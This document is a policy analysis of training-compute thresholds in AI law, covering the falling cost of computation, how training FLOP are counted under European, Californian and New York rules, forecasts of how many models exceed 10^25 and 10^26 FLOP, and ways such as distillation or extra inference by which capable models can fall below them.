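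The price of lamps can rise while the price of light falls. In an example with invented prices, a candle costs $1 and burns for ten hours, while a bulb costs $2, lasts a thousand hours and uses $10 of electricity. When households switch from candles to bulbs, the price of a lamp doubles. But the candle gives 130 lumen-hours for $1 and the bulb gives 1.3 million for $12, so the price of light falls more than 800-fold.

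Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood once produced as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, 60 hours' pay bought 52 years of light from such a bulb, about 500,000 times as much.

Lighting in the United Kingdom became cheaper mainly because lamps became more efficient. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* reports that the price of fuel and electricity fell tenfold between 1300 and 2000, while lamps became nearly 1,400 times as efficient at turning that energy into light. Together, the two changes cut the price of lighting nearly 12,000-fold, and tracking fuel prices alone would have missed almost all of that decline.

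Computing has a similar chain, from chips to operations to finished work. Nordhaus's cost per computation is the price of a service if chips are the input. But for someone who wants a translation or a weather forecast, an operation is itself an input, more like the fuel. The number of operations a job takes depends on the method, just as the fuel needed for an evening's reading depends on the lamp. Methods for training language models have improved quickly.

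Even the fall in the price of light understates how much people gained from it. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, count the hours that households no longer spent trimming wicks and cleaning lamps, and the evenings they could use for work or leisure. People also used far more light as it got cheaper, but that increase overstates how much better off they were. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, Britons in 2000 used 6,500 times as much light per person as in 1800, at less than one three-thousandth of the price.

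### Whether the decline slowed

Nordhaus's data end in 2006, about when processor clock speeds stopped rising. Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the work to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. They matched benchmark scores to release prices for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers. They also used Epoch AI's data on 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip that was designed for video and is now common in AI training (the A100, for example).

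Coyle and Hampton report their rates in base-10 logarithms, so a published figure of 8.1% means growth of 21% a year. The table converts their estimates to annual growth rates. The CPU figures are averages across four benchmarks, and the GPU figures use rated speed on 32-bit numbers.

| Chips | Period | Growth in performance per constant dollar, per year | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
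| CPUs | 2000–2005 | 57% | 5 |
| CPUs | 2005–2015 | 23% | 11 |
| CPUs | 2015–2022 | 3% | 71 |
| GPUs | 2006–2015 | 39% | 7 |
| GPUs | 2015–2022 | 21% | 12 |

The decline in cost slowed, and for CPUs it nearly stopped, but the timing is less clear. Coyle and Hampton conclude that the slowdown began in the mid-2010s and not earlier, although their CPU estimates also drop sharply after 2005. Hampton's *21st century progress in computing*, the later peer-reviewed version, dates it from 2010. Coyle and Hampton's regression allows the rate to change only in 2005 and 2015, years they chose beforehand, so it could not have detected a break in 2010.

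The average for CPUs also obscures a difference between benchmarks. Some time a single task, while others count how many tasks a machine finishes when it runs several in parallel. From 2015 to 2022, floating-point work per dollar grew about 10% a year on the parallel test, but the cost of a given speed on the single-task test rose about 15% a year. The parallel test is more relevant here because AI training splits its work across thousands of processors.

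Combining CPUs and GPUs in one index requires knowing how much of the world's computing each type does, and Coyle and Hampton had no such data. Performance per dollar grew about 4% a year after 2015 when they assumed that the GPU share rose slowly to 5% by the end of the period, and 21% a year when they assumed that it reached 50%. This problem doesn't arise for a rule about AI training, because only the GPU rate is relevant.

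For AI hardware, Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reported that costs fell 30% a year. That means 43% more operations per dollar each year, about twice Coyle and Hampton's latest rate for GPUs. The 35% assumed for SB 1047 lies between the two. It is a reasonable guess, but an agency that used either of the other rates would soon arrive at a very different limit.

### Exponential computing for steady gains

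None of these studies asks what people got for all the extra computation. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for an answer in five fields: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding (predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence) and oil exploration. They found that computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the improvement in performance, depending on the field. They also found that steady gains took exponential growth in computing power. In symbols,

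performance = a + b × log(computing power)

With a base-10 logarithm, every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount, b, to performance. If the first tenfold increase improves a forecast by one point, a second point requires 100 times the original computation, and a third requires 1,000 times.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain because algorithms improved over the same years as machines got faster, and a statistical comparison cannot cleanly separate the two effects. The shape of the curve also depends on how performance is measured. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points, the rating rises in equal steps, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent roughly triple at each step.

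For decades, the falling price of computation made it easy to overlook how much these gains cost. At the growth rate of the early 2000s, a weather service with a fixed budget could buy ten times as much computation every five years, enough for one more step of improvement. At Coyle and Hampton's recent GPU rate, the same budget buys only about 2.6 times as much after five years, so the service would have to spend nearly four times as much to keep improving at the old pace.

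The American statutory threshold is ten times the European one. If AI models trained by the same methods follow a similar curve, a model trained at the American threshold would be one step better than one trained at the European threshold, not ten times better. How much that step matters would depend on the ability in question, since it could be trivial for a chatbot's prose but decisive for its ability to help with a weapon.

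### What happens to a fixed count

At the A100 prices assumed for SB 1047, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $220 million. The next table applies three of the growth rates above, treating each as adjusted for inflation.

| Growth in operations per dollar | Cost of 10^26 operations after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (GPUs, 2015–2022) | $34 million | $5 million |
| 43% (*AI Index Report 2025*) | $6 million | $175,000 |
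| 57% (Nordhaus, since 1945) | $2.4 million | $27,000 |

Even at the slowest rate, a medium-sized company could afford the run in two decades, and at the fastest a private individual could. The choice of rate affects how soon the run becomes affordable, and changes its cost after 20 years by a factor of nearly 200. Thresholds on machine speed have the same problem. In November 2006 the world's fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had 131,072 processors and ran at 281 trillion operations per second. A single A100 is rated at 312 trillion, though on numbers with fewer bits.

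A count of operations does not measure their value to buyers. Nordhaus estimated that the computing power available per hour of work in the United States grew by a factor of about 10^12 between the middle of the twentieth century and 2005, but he did not think welfare had grown in proportion. As computation got cheaper, people put it to less and less valuable uses, so the value of an extra operation probably fell about as fast as its cost. A count of operations does not measure risk either. A weather service can perform 10^26 operations without creating anything a regulator needs to examine, which is why the American laws apply their thresholds only to operations used to train a broadly capable model.

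## Raw training FLOP

A count of raw training FLOP gives every operation the same weight. Nothing records the total directly, so a developer has to estimate it from either the model's design or the chips used to train it. Both methods involve choices that can change whether a model falls above or below a legal threshold.

### Counting from the model

For a typical language model,

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

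Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Running the model forward to get a prediction takes two of these, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the European threshold of 10^25. Training it on two trillion more tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP in total and exceed the threshold.

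Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only these active parameters belong in the formula, and a developer who enters the total parameter count can overstate training FLOP several times over.

The formula also leaves out the operations that compare each token with others in the same text, which make up a larger share of the total as texts get longer. The European Commission (2025) accepts the formula in its guidelines on the AI Act if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens the model reads at once. Every modern language model passes that test. But the 2020 study of scaling laws that the Commission cites applies the test to the width of the model's layers, not to the number of parameters. A model with layers 8,000 numbers wide fails this version of the test once texts reach about 96,000 tokens, and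 at that length the formula misses about half of the operations. Developers usually do most of their pre-training on shorter texts, so the error over a whole run is smaller.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, is rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 4,000 H100s perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in 66 days, enough to train the model with 100 billion parameters.

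A developer can look up the first three factors, but utilisation is harder to establish. In one European Commission example, the published description of an image model gave only the training time, 200,000 hours on A100 chips. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at about 10^23 FLOP, which is its threshold for a general-purpose model. At 35% utilisation, the total would have been 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold.

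Utilisation also depends on which operations the developer counts as useful. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Counting every operation would then put the example model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. The Commission lets developers leave out these repeated calculations, so the model stays below the threshold.

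### The European counting rules

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. It specifies in its guidelines which unclear cases count.

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Evaluations and attack testing |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
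| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generates. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the operations for all 100. This can matter near the threshold. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates ten trillion tokens, and the developer keeps one trillion. Generating tokens takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so all ten trillion take 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This raises the total for a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^25.

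The rule on merging stops a developer from staying under a threshold by splitting a large run into small ones. If it trains two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and averages their parameters, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer has to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins and keep tracking it afterwards, because later work by the same company counts as part of the same model, even after release. It reports the total to two significant figures, although the Commission allows an error of 30%. A reported 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler do not think the details of measurement are critical while training compute grows fourfold a year. At that pace the largest runs grow by 30% in about ten weeks, so the error matters to a company close to the threshold but makes little difference to the frontier as a whole.

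A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the operations that trained the original. For an original trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original total, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more operations.

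A limit of one third is high compared with the compute that fine-tuning usually takes. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as many operations as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A company could therefore change a model's abilities considerably while staying well below the limit. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach it.

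These counting rules do not bind courts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The much shorter rule in California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It doesn't list doubtful cases, so a developer that generates its own training data must decide what to count.

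### Sixteen bits and four bits

A chip can store each number in 16 bits, which represent 65,536 different values, or in 4 bits, which represent only 16. It can perform more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. The table compares two training runs with the same number of operations, one in each format. It assumes chips that perform 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and four times as many on 4-bit numbers, 40% utilisation, and a price of $2 per chip-hour.

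| | 16-bit run | 4-bit run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 8.3 million | 2.1 million |
| Cost | $16.7 million | $4.2 million |
| Total if each operation is weighted by its bits, relative to 16 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |

Both runs exceed the European threshold, because the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. The American state laws name no number format, so on a plain reading they also treat the two runs equally. They count integer operations too, which the European threshold does not mention. A developer that trained with 4-bit integers could therefore argue in Europe that it performed hardly any floating-point operations. The Commission would probably answer that the developer must count all computation that contributed to the model.

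Whether the law should count operations equally at every precision depends on how much a model learns from each low-precision operation. Suppose a 4-bit run needs r times as many operations as a 16-bit run to produce an equally capable model. Equal counting is right if r is 1, but if r is 4, each 4-bit operation is worth a quarter of a 16-bit one, and the law should weight operations by their bits. Developers have little reason to train in 4 bits when r is above 4, because the extra operations would cancel the gain in speed. For any run that makes commercial sense, the fair total therefore lies between the equal count and the bit-weighted count.

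Counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, is safer for a first filter than weighting them by bits. Equal counting can overstate a 4-bit run by up to a factor of four, but a closer examination can then clear a harmless model. Weighting can understate the run by the same factor, and a model that falls below the threshold may never be examined. Weighting would also make the threshold easy to evade. If a 4-bit run needs 1.2 times as many operations as a 16-bit run to produce an equally capable model, a developer could replace a 16-bit run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations with a 4-bit run of 1.44 × 10^25 and report a weighted total of 3.6 × 10^24.

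Switching to a lower-precision number format can push more models over the threshold, as cheaper hardware does. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, puts the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed, compared with the usual factor of two on older chips. A developer that switched from 16 to 8 bits on Rubin chips could go from 3 × 10^24 operations to 1.3 × 10^25 using the same chips for the same time.

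### The argument for a raw count

Heim and Koessler's case for the raw count as a first filter comes down to five premises:

- Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable.
- More capable models tend to pose more risk.
- A developer can estimate the total before training starts.
- Outsiders can check the total.
- A developer that trains with fewer operations to avoid the rule gets a weaker model.

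Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, attacks nearly every step.

The link between operations and capability rests on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the operations used in pre-training and the model's loss, or prediction error. Hooker objects that small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion. This example weakens the link less than the parameter counts suggest, because the number of operations also depends on the amount of training data. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. By the formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 3 about 7 × 10^23, so Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as many operations.

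Still, the model trained with a fifth of Falcon's operations outperformed it only seven months after Falcon's release. Hooker attributes such results to cleaner data and better training techniques. Heim and Koessler accept that better methods weaken the link between training compute and capability over time, but expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to respond.

The scaling laws also cover only part of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that no scaling law justifies a combined total, that fine-tuning adds few operations, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often to keep recounting. Their figures date from 2024, before long reinforcement learning runs became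 standard in training the leading models. Counting both stages, as Europe and California do, now seems better because a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by moving operations from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models pose more risk for two reasons. They can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. People also use and rely on them more, so their failures affect more people. Hooker objects that toxic output and leaks of private data already occur in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. She is right, but compute thresholds are meant for rarer and larger harms. Heim and Koessler agree that most rules on AI should not depend on training compute.

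Hooker's criticism of early estimates is stronger. Developers know how many operations a training run will use because they have to reserve the chips, but researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities a model will have at a given scale. A threshold can still work as a filter, since testers examine the finished model. But legislators had to choose the scale at which testing becomes worthwhile without being able to predict those abilities reliably. Hooker found no justification for 10^25 or 10^26 in any of the policies that used them, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge great uncertainty about the right level. Their premises support operations as the unit, but not any particular number of them.

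Outsiders can check a developer's reported training FLOP, but only approximately. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. To convert chip-hours into operations, it also needs to know the chips' utilisation and the number format, and the format alone can change the result by a factor of four. If a developer owns its chips, no cloud company can confirm its figures.

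Hooker warned that a vague definition of FLOP would leave loopholes, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This was a fair description of the law in mid-2024. A year later, the Commission's rules on merged parameters, private synthetic data and number formats had closed several of the gaps, although the exemptions for parent models and auxiliary models remain. Heim and Koessler's premise that training with less compute reduces capability holds only if the model's design and training method stay the same. A developer that finds a better method can train with fewer operations without losing capability. Heim and Koessler call this ordinary technical progress rather than circumvention, but the law still doesn't cover the resulting model.

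### More models above the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) contains the best-known forecast of how many models a threshold would cover. It forecasts, with 90% confidence, between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The table gives the median cumulative count for each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
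|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning start from the world's total AI compute. According to one source, this is growing 3.4-fold a year, while training compute grew 6.3-fold a year in the past. They average the two rates, giving the lower one three times the weight of the higher, and get growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of the total to training models that are released in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

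They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. The largest model of the year takes between 5% and 50% of it. In Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, each size class received about ten times as much compute as the class a tenth its size, and they assume this pattern continues. Finally, a program draws models at random from each class until the class's share of compute is used up, and counts the models above each threshold. They run this 1,000 times with different values to produce the ranges.

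Cheaper hardware accounts for only part of the increase. According to its source, the 3.4-fold growth rate combines 1.35-fold growth in the number of AI chips, 1.65-fold growth in their performance, and 1.5-fold growth in the share of this capacity used for AI. On a logarithmic scale, better chips contribute about two fifths of the growth. The rest comes from building more chips and using more of them for AI, so coverage would keep growing for a while even if chips stopped improving.

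To test their method, Kumar and Manning applied it to 2020 through 2023, and the actual model counts all fell within its ranges. For 2023, its range was 0 to 5 models above 10^25 FLOP, and there were 4. This is weak support for the method because the data behind it include those years.

Later counts are a better test but are hard to interpret. Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI count of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. Epoch AI figures from May 2026, as reported by CSIS, add up to only about 18. A cumulative count cannot fall, so the two must cover different sets of models. CSIS also reports three models above 10^26 FLOP, which is at the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025 and far below the 24 expected by the end of 2026. Secrecy may explain the shortfall, but developers may also have trained smaller models than the forecast assumed.

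The number of models with legal duties will also differ from the forecast, which includes models released only in China and some image and video models that may not count as general-purpose. The forecast leaves out companies that take on duties by modifying someone else's model. It also relies on a database of notable models, so it probably misses some less prominent ones.

### Capable models below the threshold

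Better training methods can take capable models back below the threshold, but outsiders rarely see this happen because developers keep their totals secret.

Willison (2025) quoted the writer Ethan Mollick in March 2025 as saying that, according to Anthropic, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would put the model between the European and American thresholds. Mollick added that future models would be much bigger.

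The second disclosure came on 4 December 2026 from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He announced that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them with considerably less, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Nesov quotes him as saying that these included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expected it to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

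He did not name the models, give their totals or explain how Anthropic counted. According to backslashN, he later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. It is still unclear whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train earlier models whose parameters Anthropic built on. For example, if a developer starts from a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it with another 7 × 10^25, the total is below 10^26 if the developer counts only the new run, but 1.2 × 10^26 under the European rules, which count both.

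Before the announcement, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which the formula converts to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Afterward, he lowered his guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and supposed that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers rather than 8-bit ones. An informed outsider's estimate thus fell by a factor of four, from above California's threshold for a frontier model to below it. This suggests that public information is a poor basis for verifying training compute, though a regulator with access to the company's records would do better.

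According to backslashN, the news undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models may soon need less computation than the agreements would monitor. Nesov is less worried, noting that McCandlish spoke only of most models, so Anthropic's largest ones may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and 2026 methods cut that by a factor of three (both numbers are guesses), an equally capable model would still need 10^26 FLOP.

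### The dispute over 10^25

According to IT之家, McCandlish argued that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own can miss capable models. Anthropic had called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though he admitted that it cannot see their figures.

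David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, had already criticized the lower threshold. In October he responded to a draft bill from Anthropic with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the threshold, and argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

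McCandlish's disclosure, four days later, weakens the first part of that argument. If some Claude models at the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP, 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below them, and the hundredfold gap applies only to the largest runs. The disclosure doesn't affect the point about costs. Covering only large developers would protect small firms for now, but Sacks objects to what happens as they grow and computation gets cheaper.

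McCandlish and Sacks can both be right, even about a single threshold. In a hypothetical example, an efficient leading lab learns over two years to train an equally capable model with a quarter of the operations. Over the same period, cheaper chips and a larger budget let a smaller firm that uses older methods triple the operations it uses for training.

| | Raw training FLOP, year 1 | Effective compute, year 1 | Raw training FLOP, year 3 | Effective compute, year 3 |
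|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Smaller firm | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

In year 1, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP covers only the lab, as intended. By year 3 it covers only the smaller firm, even though the lab's model has almost seven times as much effective compute. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover the lab again but keep the firm covered, as Sacks fears. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt the firm but leave the lab exempt too, as McCandlish fears. No threshold in raw FLOP can cover the lab without the firm, because the firm now uses more operations to train a weaker model.

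The European Commission could correct both errors. It could designate the lab's model despite its low total, and lift the extra duties from the smaller firm if that firm showed its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California has no procedure for either correction.

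## Computation that a training total leaves out

The leading lab in the last example fell below the threshold because it found a better training method. A developer can also stay below a threshold by relying on computation that the total does not count. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that AI companies also spend heavily on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release.

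### Four routes to a capable model

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify four ways to build a capable model below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model heavily or use an existing model as a teacher for a new one. It can also expand a trained model by adding untrained parameters, so that the larger model starts partly trained. Finally, it can leave the model as it is and use more inference compute on each answer.

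| Route | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable general improvement from about 15% extra training compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original total |
| Reuse | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Lower the threshold tenfold, or cover every model whose teacher is above it |
| Expansion | 20–76% less training compute | Lower a threshold of 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25 |
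| Heavy inference | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Add the training equivalent of the extra inference |

Fine-tuning is now the least troublesome of the four, because Europe, California and New York count a developer's own fine-tuning in full. This is stricter than the proposed 15% rule. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 14% of that amount to fine-tune it, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, but the 15% rule would ignore the fine-tuning. The rule could also miss important changes. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

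When a developer trains a small model and then expands it, the total compute can be half of what an equally capable model would have needed from scratch, even if the law counts every operation spent on both versions. But any better training method also reduces the compute needed, so it is hard to see why a legislature should adjust the threshold for expansion alone.

### Distillation and New York's changing law

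The most common form of reuse is distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model's answers to many questions. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell only the student. The European rules leave the teacher's training out of the student's total.

The tenfold saving is a rough upper estimate, based partly on student models a tenth the size of their teachers, which may not match their teachers' ability. In the comparison of language models that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary models of equal performance, a 2.5-fold saving. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so a benchmark comparison may overstate their ability.

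New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models, then decided against it. The bill as introduced, on the New York State Senate's site, defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The version passed in June 2025, according to Senate records, defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

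The governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment removed the distillation clause and the dollar threshold (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a student with 5 × 10^24. At the A100 prices assumed earlier, training the student costs about $11 million. The student counted as a frontier model under the June 2025 text. Under the current text it doesn't qualify, because it has a twentieth of the necessary compute, unless a court treats distillation as a "material modification" of the teacher. The change in the text matters most when an outside company trains the student on the teacher's public answers, because that company may have no frontier model of its own and therefore no duties.

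But the old clause would have been hard to apply. Nobody can tell whether a student's capabilities are similar to its teacher's until the student has been trained. An outside company could also deny having used the teacher's answers, and a regulator would have trouble proving otherwise.

### How inference substitutes for training

Extra inference can greatly improve a trained model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the Go program AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead and about 5,185 when it searched through possible continuations.

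A language model can use extra inference to write out a longer chain of reasoning, or to attempt the same question many times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 95%. But someone still has to recognise the right answer. Tests can help with this for a computer program but not for an essay.

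Without a checker, the user can take the most common answer, which works less well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) analyses the difference. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and is right 60% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the rest. As the number of attempts grows, its score approaches 100% with a perfect checker but only 50% with majority voting, because more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win on the harder half.

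*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of how much extra inference makes up for less training compute. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much. The two token counts imply a smaller increase, about 14 times.

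A larger model performs more operations per token, so the ratio of tokens may overstate how much more computation the smaller model needs. If ten times the training compute goes with about three times as many parameters, a smaller model that uses 14 times as many tokens as the larger one performs only about 4.5 times as many operations.

Other estimates are similar. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), for example, suggests counting each order of magnitude of inference compute as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute.

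| Estimate | Training equivalent of ten times more inference |
|---|---|
| Ord, full range | 3 to 10 times |
| Ord, rule of thumb | 5 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, repeated attempts at a mathematics benchmark | 5 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 5 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 7 times |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ord's range and much of Pistillo and Villalobos's analysis draw on the same 2023 study by Villalobos and David Atkinson. Ruiloba Portilla's data are newer, but they rely on estimated training totals for most closed models and do not cover repeated attempts.

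### Where the exchange fails

More attempts do not help if a model has no chance of solving a problem. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues therefore assume that the model cannot solve some share of tasks, so its score levels off below 100% even with a perfect checker. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns from additional tokens among models from every release period, although newer models could usually use more tokens before their scores stopped rising.

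Small models also tend to gain less from extra inference on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger model was trained with about nine times as much compute. It gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which extra inference beats extra training only when the task is easy enough and the checker is good.

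Gaps in a model's knowledge are sometimes easier to fix. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) describes a system that looked up passages from its training data while answering and combined several attempts. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, this improved results as much as using at least 11 times the pre-training compute would have, though the gain varied by subject.

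### A model just below the European threshold

The earlier model, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so 100 attempts at a question take 2 × 10^16. If making ten times as many attempts improves performance as much as using five times the training compute, then making 100 attempts is equivalent to using 25 times the training compute. On a suitable task, the model would then perform like one trained with about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above even the American threshold.

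Adding inference operations to the training total would not reveal the effect of repeated attempts. Answering a million questions with 100 attempts each takes 2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2% of the training run. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need answers to only a few questions, and can make far more attempts at each.

Relying on heavy inference is a poor way to avoid regulation for a popular product, because a company that trained much less to stay below a threshold would need more compute to answer every query. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows how the cheapest division of compute over a model's life depends on the rate at which inference can substitute for training. At the rate Ruiloba Portilla states, a developer should spend about 58% of its compute on training and 42% on inference.

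Two models with the same training total can also differ in how much computation they need for each attempt at a task. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), a study of more than 100 models, found that a developer planning on many attempts should train a smaller model on more text. A model with 50 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens has the same training total as the larger model, 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but it can make 200 attempts with the operations that the larger model needs for 100.

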